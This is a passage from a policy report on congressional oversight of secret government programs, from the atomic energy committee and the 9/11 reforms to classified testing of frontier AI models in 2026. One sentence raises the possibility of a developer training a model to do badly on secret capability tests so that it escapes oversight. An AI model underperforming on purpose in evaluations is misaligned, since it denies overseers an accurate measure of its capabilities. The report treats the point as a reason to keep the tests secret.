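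### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress created the joint committee in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal suggested in 1961 that Congress may have modeled it on the four committee chairmen who handled the atomic bomb's secret funding during World War II. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* draws on their study to describe how the committee worked.

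The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each house and received every bill on atomic energy. It sent the same bill to the House and the Senate, which usually passed it as written. If the two chambers passed different versions, members of the joint committee negotiated the compromise among themselves.

The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and told every other agency to answer the committee's questions on the subject. Senator Stuart Symington saw the difference when he joined in 1971, after serving on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them.

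The committee could also intervene before the agency acted. From 1951 the agency had to send the committee any plan to share restricted atomic data with another country and then wait 30 days. Congress later applied similar waiting periods to other decisions, including some long-term contracts. The committee rarely had to block anything, since the agency usually consulted it first. The committees that oversee covert action today have no such waiting period.

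The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. Its members had no term limits and could join without giving up another committee seat, so few left. They could claim a good deal of credit for the hydrogen bomb and for saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, from opposition within the Navy.

They also shared a strong belief in nuclear power. The committee pressed a cautious agency to expand its programs, and from 1957 it used authorization bills to start projects that the executive branch opposed. One of its members, Representative Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that there was only "a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the agency. Symington was shocked by the influence within the committee of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's nuclear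 propulsion program.

By the early 1970s, more members of Congress were worried about reactor safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which critics said could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Two years later the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other committees had been taking over the joint committee's work, and in August 1977 both houses abolished it, a few weeks after the House created its intelligence committee.

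The early CIA subcommittees learned little because they asked few questions. The atomic committee learned a great deal and often forced the executive branch to give way, but despite its expertise it was not skeptical of the program it oversaw and usually wanted more of it. Although the committee was close to the program, it was not obedient, and it fought Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission under President Eisenhower, when he withheld information.

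Congress would have had trouble recreating the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the kind of congressional veto the committee had held. The Congressional Research Service noted that the intelligence committees already had the right to be "fully and currently informed". The atomic committee had the same right but was fairly passive in its first three years. It became powerful partly because of its members' personalities and because presidents did not push back effectively.

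### What the Senate adopted in 2004

In August 2004 the Senate's leaders appointed 22 senators to study the Commission's proposals for the chamber. They included Ted Stevens and Robert Byrd, the leaders of the Appropriations Committee, and John Warner and Carl Levin, the leaders of Armed Services. The senators who stood to lose the most power therefore helped decide what the Senate would consider.

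On October 7 Senator John McCain proposed moving control of intelligence funding from the Appropriations Committee to the Intelligence Committee, and the Senate rejected the proposal 74 to 23. Two days later the Senate passed Senate Resolution 445 by 79 to 6, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 445* (2004) describes the resolution's main changes.

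| The Commission's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| A joint committee | Neither house created one |
| One committee in each house to authorize and appropriate | The Senate voted it down; the House did not adopt it |
| Seven or nine members from each house | The Senate went from 17 to 15; the House still had 20 in 2012 |
| A majority of no more than one seat | The Senate already had this; the House had 12 Republicans and 8 Democrats in 2012 |
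| No term limits | The Senate ended its eight-year limit |
| A subcommittee for oversight | The Senate resolution established one |
| A single committee in each house for homeland security | The Senate named one but left large parts of the department to other committees |

The end of term limits was the clearest success, though the Commission was not solely responsible for it. The Senate Intelligence Committee had already voted to end them in May 2004, according to Government Executive's *Senate intelligence panel approves authorization bill* (2004). The change took no power from other committees, which probably made it easier to adopt. The resolution also moved the Intelligence Committee into the Senate's top tier of committees.

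Other committees protected their jurisdiction over homeland security. The 9/11 Commission had found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. The Senate responded by adding "Homeland Security" to the name of its Governmental Affairs Committee. But it kept the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, airport security and most immigration work out of that committee's jurisdiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Summary* (2004).

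### How the appropriators kept control

Senate Resolution 445 also called for a new intelligence subcommittee within the Appropriations Committee. Under this compromise, the appropriators would keep control of intelligence funding, but the subcommittee would consider it as a whole instead of as a small part of the defense budget.

The appropriators did not set up the subcommittee as planned. In March 2008, 14 of the 15 members of the Intelligence Committee asked the Senate's leaders for such a subcommittee, but with seats for some of their own members. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Halchin and Kaiser 2012) describes the reply from Byrd, by then chairman of the Appropriations Committee, and Thad Cochran, that committee's senior Republican. The two wrote that giving a smaller group of senators authority over intelligence was "precisely the wrong way" to improve oversight. They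 also argued that money for intelligence affected foreign policy and other matters that different subcommittees handled.

Jay Rockefeller and Christopher Bond, the Intelligence Committee's leaders, introduced a resolution that September to create the subcommittee anyway. It failed, and so did a 2009 proposal by Senator Russell Feingold to give the Intelligence Committee the power to appropriate.

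In 2007 the two committees agreed to let each other's members and cleared staff read their bills and secret annexes before the Senate acted on them. Their leaders could also speak to the other committee before it settled its bill, but the authorizers got no vote on funding. Rockefeller thought the agreement had "made great strides". Bond, who sat on both committees, called it "ineffective".

Porter Goss, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, rejected the Commission's finding at his first hearing on its proposals in 2004, Holman reported for PBS. The House tried a limited reform only after Democrats won control. In January 2007 it created a panel within the Appropriations Committee, made up of ten appropriators and three members of the Intelligence Committee. The panel studied intelligence spending and advised the defense subcommittee, which still wrote the spending bill.

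After Republicans won back the House, they disbanded the panel in 2011. Instead, three appropriators began attending the Intelligence Committee's hearings and briefings. Mike Rogers, the committee's new chairman, said this would give appropriators "important insights" into the agencies they funded. It may well have, but Intelligence Committee members lost their formal role in discussions of the agencies' funding.

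### The case against a single committee

Appropriators had an interest in defending their power, but some of the arguments against the Commission's plan were good. Senator Daniel Inouye, the senior Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, said that soldiers depend on intelligence and that his subcommittee could weigh military and intelligence needs together. A separate committee might have favored the president's advisers over commanders in the field.

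Congress also had some historical reason for caution. In the late 19th century both houses moved many spending bills from the appropriations committees to authorizing committees, then moved them back in 1920 and 1922. Some scholars think this change contributed to higher spending, although wars and the economy also mattered. Secrecy would have made spending even harder to restrain, because Congress could not publicly enforce a ceiling on a secret budget total.

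Members of a merged committee might also have spent so much time on the budget that they neglected to ask whether programs worked. The Commission had tried to prevent this by proposing an oversight subcommittee.

A joint committee carried a larger risk because Congress would have no second intelligence committee to notice if it grew too close to the agencies. The Center for American Progress argued that committees with different perspectives check one another, and cited Green and Rosenthal's finding that the atomic committee had presented Congress with one bill and few alternatives. Small committees without term limits would also produce fewer former members, so fewer people in either house would know enough to question the committees. A senior Republican Senate aide told Roll Call that a joint committee would "weaken oversight, not strengthen it", and that nobody wanted to serve on one (*Panel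 That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004).

Supporters replied that agencies would speak more openly to one small group. The Gang of Four's experience offers little support for this claim, since the CIA briefed only four leaders on its interrogations and still did not answer Bob Graham's questions.

The mining of Nicaragua's harbors supports both sides of the debate over a joint committee. In a joint committee, senators would have learned of the mining when House members did, more than a month before Casey mentioned it to them in a single sentence. But Boland and his allies, who wanted to end the whole contra program, might have lost the vote in a joint committee and been left without a House committee in which to keep trying.

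### The Commission's grades and later assessments

After the Commission disbanded, its ten members continued their work privately as the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. On December 5, 2005, they graded the government on 41 recommendations (Falkenrath, *9/11 Commission*, 2005). They gave a B for the new post of director of national intelligence, which Congress had created the year before (9/11 Public Discourse Project, 2005), and a D for intelligence oversight reform, which Congress could have carried out without the president (Fox News, *Former Sept. 11 Panel Gives U.S. Bad Report Card*).

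One of the five failing grades was for keeping the intelligence budget secret. The 9/11 Commission had wanted the government to publish the total and the amount for each agency. It argued that enemies would learn little from the total about how the agencies worked, while secrecy made it hard for anyone to judge priorities. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring publication of the total, but the amounts for each agency are still secret.

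Hamilton and Thomas Kean, the Commission's chairman, later led another group that reviewed the recommendations. In 2010 they acknowledged "some progress" on intelligence oversight. A year later, on the tenth anniversary of the attacks, their group said that oversight of intelligence and homeland security, which it had found dysfunctional in 2004, was still dysfunctional.

Shortly before the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) gave a more favorable account, crediting the Commission's findings with "significant changes" in congressional oversight, among other reforms. The Senate committee's membership rules did change significantly, but the appropriators in both houses kept control of intelligence funding.

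## Why legislators neglect secret oversight, and evidence that it sometimes works

The appropriators who kept control of intelligence funding were defending power they already had, but that does not explain why many of the members assigned to watch secret programs put so little effort into it. The usual answer starts from *The Electoral Connection*, a 1974 book in which the political scientist David Mayhew asked how members of Congress would behave if they cared only about re-election. He argued that they would make their names known, claim credit for benefits to their districts and take positions that voters like, and would design the rules of Congress to help them do so.

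Secret oversight offers few of these rewards. A member who spends a year studying a classified satellite cannot put it in a newsletter or tell voters how much money she saved. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, told the political scientist Amy Zegart that nobody gets a bridge built or a road paved by serving on the intelligence committee. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* also quotes him calling the work "an act of patriotism".

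Knowing a secret can also hurt a member, as it hurt Lucien Nedzi over the Family Jewels and Nancy Pelosi over waterboarding. Members who never ask have less to answer for, which may be one reason why Congress, as *From Consensus to Fracture* (2026) puts it, often wished to stay at arm's length from covert operations during the Cold War.

### Why secrecy disables the alarms

Legislators may have good reason to skip routine inspections. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways of supervising government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. They argued that legislators sensibly prefer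 fire alarms, because patrols take a lot of time and often turn up things that bother nobody, while an alarm points members to a problem that voters already want fixed.

*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) begins with what looks like a typical alarm. Reporters revealed misconduct in "I'm 10-15", a Facebook group that border agents used. Every major news outlet covered the story, and a House committee investigated. More than two years later, the committee reported that the border agency had known about the misconduct for years and had punished it leniently.

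Secrecy can prevent the complaints, news reports and lawsuits that would otherwise alert legislators to a problem. A woman whose phone records go to the NSA does not know it, so she does not complain. An interest group cannot challenge a decision it has never heard of. A reporter needs a source who will risk prison, and courts usually dismiss a lawsuit from someone who cannot prove that the program affected her. The remaining warnings are an employee's complaint, which has to pass through officials in the intelligence agencies, and a leak, which is usually a crime.

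Congress therefore has to rely on patrols. In *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, Loch Johnson (2003) estimated that alarms had led to about three years of intense investigation since 1975. These alarms included the *New York Times* reports of 1974, Iran-Contra, the discovery of the Russian spy Aldrich Ames inside the CIA, and the September 11 attacks. For the rest of those 28 years, he wrote, Congress depended on patrols by individually motivated members of the intelligence committees, "however few".

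Patrolling can be popular with legislators when voters reward it. Johnson cites research by Joel Aberbach, who found that by the 1980s patrolling had become more common than responding to alarms in domestic policy. Aberbach's explanation was that the public had lost faith in government, so members could win credit by finding faults in existing programs. Overseers of secret programs usually cannot tell the public about the faults they find.

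### What the figures show

Zegart tested the electoral explanation by comparing the intelligence committees with other congressional committees. She and Julie Quinn called the pattern "the electoral disconnection", a play on Mayhew's title. Zegart interviewed more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional aides. Nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

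| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77; Oversight and Government Reform 91; Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills the Senate committee considered per year, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118; Banking 161; Commerce 241 |
| Senators with at least ten years on the committee, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%; Banking 31% |
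| House members with at least ten years on the committee, 1975–2008 | 5% | Armed Services 32%; Banking 23% |
| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15% | Armed Services up 59%; Banking about the same |

Zegart counted the hearings of 15 committees in five different years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in four of those years.

Few outside groups also teach members about intelligence or reward them for learning about it. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, 1,101 dealt with foreign policy of any kind. A company can lobby publicly for a fighter plane but not for a secret satellite. As one aide told Zegart, "legislators can't go and hold intelligence awareness fund-raisers in the district". Iowa's senators learn about farming because their voters farm, but no state depends on intelligence in the same way.

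Most members therefore start with little knowledge of the subject. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress that took office in 2009 had worked in an intelligence agency, while typically at least a third of the armed services committees' members had military experience. Bob Graham said learning the basics usually took half a senator's eight-year term on the intelligence committee. One aide estimated that fewer than half the members came to read the classified material. The appropriators had even less time. Senator Christopher Bond said the Senate's defense subcommittee usually dealt with the whole intelligence bill in "about twenty minutes".

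The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could have supplied some of the missing expertise, but intelligence agencies and the Justice Department had kept it from auditing the CIA for more than 40 years. About 1,000 GAO employees held top secret clearances in 2008, but only 73 were cleared for the most sensitive intelligence.

The hearing counts are weaker evidence than they look. Most intelligence committee hearings are closed, according to the Lugar Center's *Category Descriptions*. Zegart included classified hearings, so closed hearings alone do not explain the low totals. But outsiders cannot tell whether members at a closed hearing questioned witnesses closely or just watched a presentation. The counts also leave out informal work by staff, which Aberbach found to be the most common form of oversight. For example, they would probably not include the monthly sessions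 in which Senate aides watched recordings of drone strikes.

Comparing bills is even less fair, because the intelligence committees' main legislative job is to write one bill a year. Congress's failure to pass that bill is better evidence of neglect. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the Congress of 2005 and 2006 was the first in three decades not to enact one. Congress did not pass another until 2010.

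Few members of either committee served ten years, mostly because both committees limited terms for most of the period. Zegart thinks members liked the limits because the limits let them move to committees that did more for their voters. The official reason was to stop overseers from growing too close to the agencies, but she points out that Congress never applied this reasoning to the armed services committees. That is a good point, but it is odd that senators abolished their limits in 2004 if the limits suited them so well.

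Zegart also found that powerful members had been avoiding the committees. The share of the Senate committee's members who held top posts elsewhere in the chamber or sat on Appropriations fell from 73 percent in 1987 to 33 percent in 2007. But the share had been 35 percent in 1977, so the decline depends on starting from 1987, just after the Iran-Contra affair became public. The House share stayed between 44 and 47 percent until 1997 and then fell to 25 percent, which supports her finding better.

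All of these figures measure effort or experience, not results. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* notes the same weakness in almost all empirical political science research on oversight, which records whether oversight takes place but not whether it works.

Zegart concluded that oversight would probably not improve much even if the executive branch told Congress everything at once, because members would still lack the expertise to ask good questions and the budget power to punish evasive answers. The experience of the early CIA subcommittees supports her conclusion, since directors offered them more than they wanted to hear. The interrogation program fits less well, because more information clearly changed what members did. Congress voted to ban the techniques after the full committees learned about them.

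She also predicted that oversight was unlikely to improve under President Obama, because members' incentives would stay the same whichever party held power. Yet during his presidency, Dianne Feinstein's committee completed its interrogation study and began the drone reviews. Neither appears to have helped her much with California voters.

### Scandals and personalities

Johnson gives more weight to events and individuals. The University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight* quotes him as saying, after Edward Snowden's leak, that "it really takes a shock in the intelligence system" before members give these issues their full attention. Waiting for a shock can be dangerous. By Johnson's account, the CIA had warned in reports since 1995 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. The reports reached senior officials and the intelligence committees, but nobody acted to tighten airport security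 before September 2001.

Johnson also sorts overseers into four types, and a Lawfare review of his book *Spy Watching* gives an example of each. An "ostrich", such as Barry Goldwater in his early years, prefers not to look. A "cheerleader", such as Newt Gingrich, promotes the agencies. A "lemon-sucker", such as Daniel Patrick Moynihan, consistently finds fault with them. A "guardian", such as Lee Hamilton, supports the agencies but keeps examining their budgets and operations. In *The Church Committee Investigation of 1975 and the Evolution of Modern Intelligence*, Johnson (2008) considers the guardian the best fit for a democracy.

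Members can change type, sometimes for personal reasons. Goldwater became more critical after the mining of Nicaragua's harbors. Edward Boland often tried to restrain aggressive oversight in his early years as the House committee's chairman, until two junior members, Les Aspin and Romano Mazzoli, pushed him to act. Richard Shelby did little at first on the Senate committee. By Johnson's account, he took up oversight "with a vengeance" after CIA director George Tenet failed to invite him to the ceremony naming the agency's headquarters for George H. W. Bush.

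By 2003, Johnson counted nine of the two committees' 17 chairmen as strong overseers, whether they mainly supported or criticized the agencies. Even a guardian could fail, as Hamilton did when he accepted Robert McFarlane's denials. Johnson concluded that committees should put witnesses under oath and still check what they say.

Zegart argues in *Eyes on Spies* that many of the biggest problems lie with Congress as an institution, not with its parties or personalities. Her view is compatible with Johnson's, since incentives can explain why most members do little, while personality helps explain who makes the effort anyway. But if only eight members know about a program, the group may not include anyone inclined to make that effort.

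### An illustration with invented numbers

If each member who hears about a secret program has a 10 percent chance of spotting a serious problem in it, independently of the others, then the chance that four members all miss it is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent. The chance that at least one notices is therefore 34 percent. It rises to 57 percent with eight members and about 99 percent with forty, roughly the size of the two intelligence committees together.

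In a restricted briefing, members hear the same official describe the program in the same words, and they often have no notes or staff. If the official leaves out a fact that should worry them, they will probably all miss the problem. Their chances of noticing it would be close to independent if they had different documents, advisers and backgrounds.

Suppose, for example, that half of all briefings omit the key fact. When the fact is included, each member has a 20 percent chance of seeing the problem, so each still has a 10 percent chance overall. The group's chance can't exceed 50 percent, however many members attend. If all members notice exactly the same things, a group of forty is no more likely to see the problem than a single member.

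| Members informed | Independent chances | Half of briefings omit the key fact | All notice the same things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 30% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 42% | 10% |
| 40 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

The same arithmetic applies to leaks, which worried Grant Shapps when he decided not to tell more members of Parliament about the Afghan data. If each person has a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 percent with eight people and 33 percent with forty. If half the briefings omit the key fact, going from eight members to forty adds 25 percentage points to the risk of a leak but only 8 to the chance of spotting the problem.

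These numbers are made up, and a missed abuse may do far more damage than a leak. Still, they give some reason to think that giving eight members documents and expert staff could help more than giving forty members the same thin briefing. Even then, a member who spots a problem has to persuade someone to fix it.

### Programs that overseers changed

Overseers have sometimes succeeded. The Senate committee made Reagan rewrite his Nicaragua finding in 1983, and Peter Hoekstra, by his own account, got President George W. Bush to change a policy. According to a 2007 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, Bush approved a CIA plan in 2004 to help moderate candidates in Iraq's coming election, but the White House withdrew it after Pelosi, then the House minority leader, raised objections with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. Pelosi had no veto, so she depended on Rice being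 open to persuasion. Whether this was good oversight depends on one's view of the plan, since Iran was reportedly backing its own candidates.

Committees have also helped end expensive programs. In 2009, a congressional aide told Zegart that the Senate had objected, with bipartisan support, to three satellite programs in the previous five years. "Two of the three have been killed", the aide said, though both had received money for "longer than they should have". The stealth satellite that Mike McConnell canceled in 2007 may have been one of them.

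The CIA's program to arm Syrian rebels, Operation Timber Sycamore, is a more doubtful case. According to an essay reposted by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, press investigations and memoirs contain no evidence that the committees used their powers to stop or seriously change the program. But the *Washington Post* reported in June 2015 that the House committee had voted to cut the program's funding by as much as 20 percent. One committee's vote cannot cut a budget by itself, but it does show that members were not approving the program automatically.

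Some members kept working on intelligence with little prospect of public credit. Johnson writes that Porter Goss, often accused of cheerleading, spent more time in the House committee's offices than any previous chairman. The senators who voted year after year against the stealth satellite could not tell voters what they were opposing. Zegart acknowledges that some legislators have a strong personal interest in a subject and others want national security experience before running for president. Her theory is about what most members will do, so a few dedicated overseers do not refute it.

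### Why successes are hard to count

The public hears about secret oversight mainly when it fails. A bad program that overseers do not stop may continue for years until an insider leaks it, and then lawsuits and inquiries produce hundreds of pages about it. If overseers stop it early, there is less to expose, and the people who know about it have little reason to talk.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the committees quietly corrected 30 of 40 bad programs. If five of the ten failures leaked but only one of the 30 successes did, oversight would seem to the public to fail five times out of six, although it had worked three times out of four.

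The evidence can also be biased toward success, because some failures have never leaked and many accounts of success come from people with a reason to claim it. Hoekstra did not say which policy he had changed, so outsiders cannot check whether he deserved the credit.

The threat of oversight leaves even less evidence. Intelligence officials told Zegart about "the threat of the green felt table", the possibility of having to explain themselves at a congressional hearing. An official who drops a reckless proposal for fear of that hearing may never tell the committees about it, so from the outside, Zegart writes, this "looks like no oversight at all".

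Histories based on official records can recover some of these cases. Snider covers the years up to 2004, but he wrote for the CIA, and much of the record remains classified. Estimating how often oversight works would require a sample that did not depend on leaks, such as every finding from a given decade and what the committees did about each one. Only someone with access to the committees' files could compile it.

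## Classified AI work and what cleared overseers could see of it

In the cases so far, someone inside the government generally understood the secret program, even when Congress did not. CIA officers knew what they had done to Abu Zubaydah, and Navy analysts knew that the A-12 was over its ceiling. Secret work that relies on artificial intelligence (AI) may have no one who understands it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, calls this problem a "double black box". Official secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing the work, and neither the officials who do it nor, generally, the AI system's programmers can see how the system reached its recommendation. Deeks set out the idea in *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that preceded her 2025 book of the same name.

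Overseers therefore have to judge both a decision and the system behind it. According to Deeks, the Pentagon already uses software to find threatening activity, and potentially targets, in thousands of hours of drone footage. If such a program marks a building as an arms depot and a missile destroys it, a committee aide can ask the analyst why he chose the building, but the analyst may know only that the program marked it.

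The aide would next ask how often the program is wrong, and a truthful answer can still mislead. Suppose the program correctly classifies 95 percent of depots and 95 percent of other buildings, and it searches 10,000 buildings, ten of which are depots. It will mark nine or ten depots and about 500 other buildings. An official could truthfully tell Congress that the program is 95 percent accurate, even though about 98 percent of the buildings it marks are not depots.

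In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center recounts the argument that Congress may not learn whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, or why an AI-powered weapon failed. Members may then not know which incidents to investigate.

Human judgment can also be hard to check. An analyst can be wrong about his own reasons, and the aides who watched recordings of drone strikes had trouble checking such reasons. Experts working for a committee could test an AI system on thousands of old cases with known outcomes, which they could not do with an analyst, but they would need the agency to give them both the system and the cases.

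### The unpublished testing framework

The federal government's program for testing advanced AI models began with an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos had found long-overlooked weaknesses in important software, and officials worried that criminals or foreign governments would use similar models to attack computer systems.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

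The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which AI developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early to strengthen their defenses. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement.

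The order's text classifies the process for measuring models but not the framework. It also contains no duty to tell Congress about either one.

A White House official said on August 3 that the AI framework had been finished by its August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials would not say what it contained or who had seen it. They went over it with companies the next day and planned to share details only with participants. The AI Now Institute named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

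Reports differ on what the companies knew before that meeting. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said those three companies and Meta had not seen details. Both could be true if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final version. In either case, private companies learned more about the framework than most members of Congress.

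Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would keep the models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that officials from several offices would review them. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or disclose which companies had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its new Astra model.

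### What lawmakers asked for

On August 3, five Democratic senators, including Senate Intelligence Committee vice chairman Mark Warner, wrote to the administration about its limits on access to advanced models. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the letter followed the administration's order that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models. OpenAI had also limited access to a model after talks with officials. The senators called the process "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it could drive customers to Chinese models.

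They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The request was sensible because other members and the public could have read the main answer while the committees received the secret details. In October two Democratic senators wrote again, this time about the industry's influence on the still-secret framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

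Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also wanted to know which legal authority the government was relying on. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) asserted that there was none. In September the group narrowed its request to a few kinds of records and reached an agreement with the government. The administration then still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

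The refusal came in a letter dated October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which Protect Democracy posted. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them.

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
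| A draft executive order of May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The national security exemption covers classified material. Yet TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that in the summer a White House spokesperson had defended the framework's secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The spokesperson may have spoken loosely, or officials may have classified some of the framework later.

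A congressional committee could still demand the 60 withheld pages, because the Freedom of Information Act provides that it does not authorize withholding information from Congress. The executive branch might resist by claiming executive privilege, especially for the legal advice.

### Whether any committee heard more

No briefing of a congressional committee on the framework has become public. Allen wrote that the program had no oversight from Congress, and TechRadar described Congress as in the dark, but a nonprofit suing the government would not necessarily know about a closed briefing. Warner's signature is better evidence for the period before August 3, since he would normally be among the first members to hear about classified work at the NSA. A few leaders may have been briefed privately in the months since then.

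The law does not clearly require the NSA to tell Congress that it is testing a company's model. Such testing is not covert action, and the notice rules for special access and controlled access programs apply only if officials have placed the testing in one of those categories. The general duty to inform the intelligence committees remains, but the NSA could argue that checking a company's product for dangerous abilities is not a significant intelligence activity.

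The order also divides the work among agencies that answer to different committees. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, for instance, while others oversee the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Only the party leaders could easily claim an interest in all of it. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton already reports to the intelligence committees, so this could give them a stronger claim to information.

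### The case for secret tests

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly and so avoid the covered category. Publishing the tests might also reveal which software weaknesses the NSA knows about, or how capable a model must be before it helps with American cyber operations. An opinion column in Semafor argued that the tests give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive tools, which it would want to keep private anyway. It also pointed out that governments do not approve drugs or test cars in secret.

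These reasons apply much less to the rules for taking part, the legal authority or the government's duties toward the companies. The business exemption has some merit, since the government said it drew the list of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. But a hospital or bank without early access may still want to know how officials chose among applicants.

Critics from different political camps objected. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors binding AI rules, wrote that if only the companies know the rulebook, "it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, expected the closed process to be arbitrary and burdensome. The Center for American Progress called it a de facto licensing system and urged Congress to hold hearings. That label may be fair if companies cannot safely refuse, but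 this is hard to judge because the text is unpublished. In October, Adam Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

The arguments for keeping the tests secret from rivals do not justify withholding them from cleared overseers. The intelligence committees already receive information about American cyber operations. Their aides would also need technical help, because a list of tasks and scores means little to someone who cannot tell whether the tasks are hard.

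### AI in military and intelligence operations

In late October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia also asked the White House for a closed briefing on the use of AI in military operations, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They cited a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, and a misidentified ship that the military had prepared to intercept. They wrote that intercepting it could have started a war with China.

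In their letter, Raskin and Garcia presented both as examples of AI misuse but did not establish AI's role in either. They wrote that if the military had killed the children because of a chatbot's bad advice, Americans had a right to know.

Their letter also dealt with Trump's own use of AI. In December 2025 he reportedly spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, and asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured Maduro the next month. If the report is right, Trump asked a commercial chatbot about the plan before the Gang of Eight heard of it. A hypothetical question would not necessarily have revealed a secret, but the company running a chatbot can generally keep a record of what users ask.

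Raskin and Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked for the briefing by November 11. They wrote as members of the minority, and their committees do not usually oversee secret military work. What the defense and intelligence committees have heard in closed session about AI in these operations is not public.

Military use of AI is also moving onto classified networks. These networks carry work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, and Pentagon officials hope AI can summarize information for the people who make those decisions, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Reuters also warned that chatbots can invent information that sounds plausible.

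Congress has required some reporting on military AI in recent defense acts. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. The 2025 act requires the Pentagon to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed. The 2026 act requires a report, due early in 2027, from a new Pentagon committee on the most advanced AI. The weapons requirements probably would not cover a chatbot that summarizes intelligence for a human planner, because it is not itself a weapon.

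Intelligence agencies largely decide for themselves whether a new use of AI is significant enough to report. In October 2024, President Biden ordered agencies to make yearly inventories of national security AI with a high impact on rights and safety. Patel points out that the order did not provide for publishing the inventories, and suggests that Congress require unclassified summaries. Congress could also require agencies to send the full inventories to the committees, so that aides would at least know what to ask about.

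### Fewer people to object

Most of the secret programs in the earlier cases became public because people talked, resigned or copied documents. Albert Engel heard rumors about the atomic bomb project partly because so many people worked on it. Edward Snowden could reveal the telephone program because the NSA needed contractors to run its computers.

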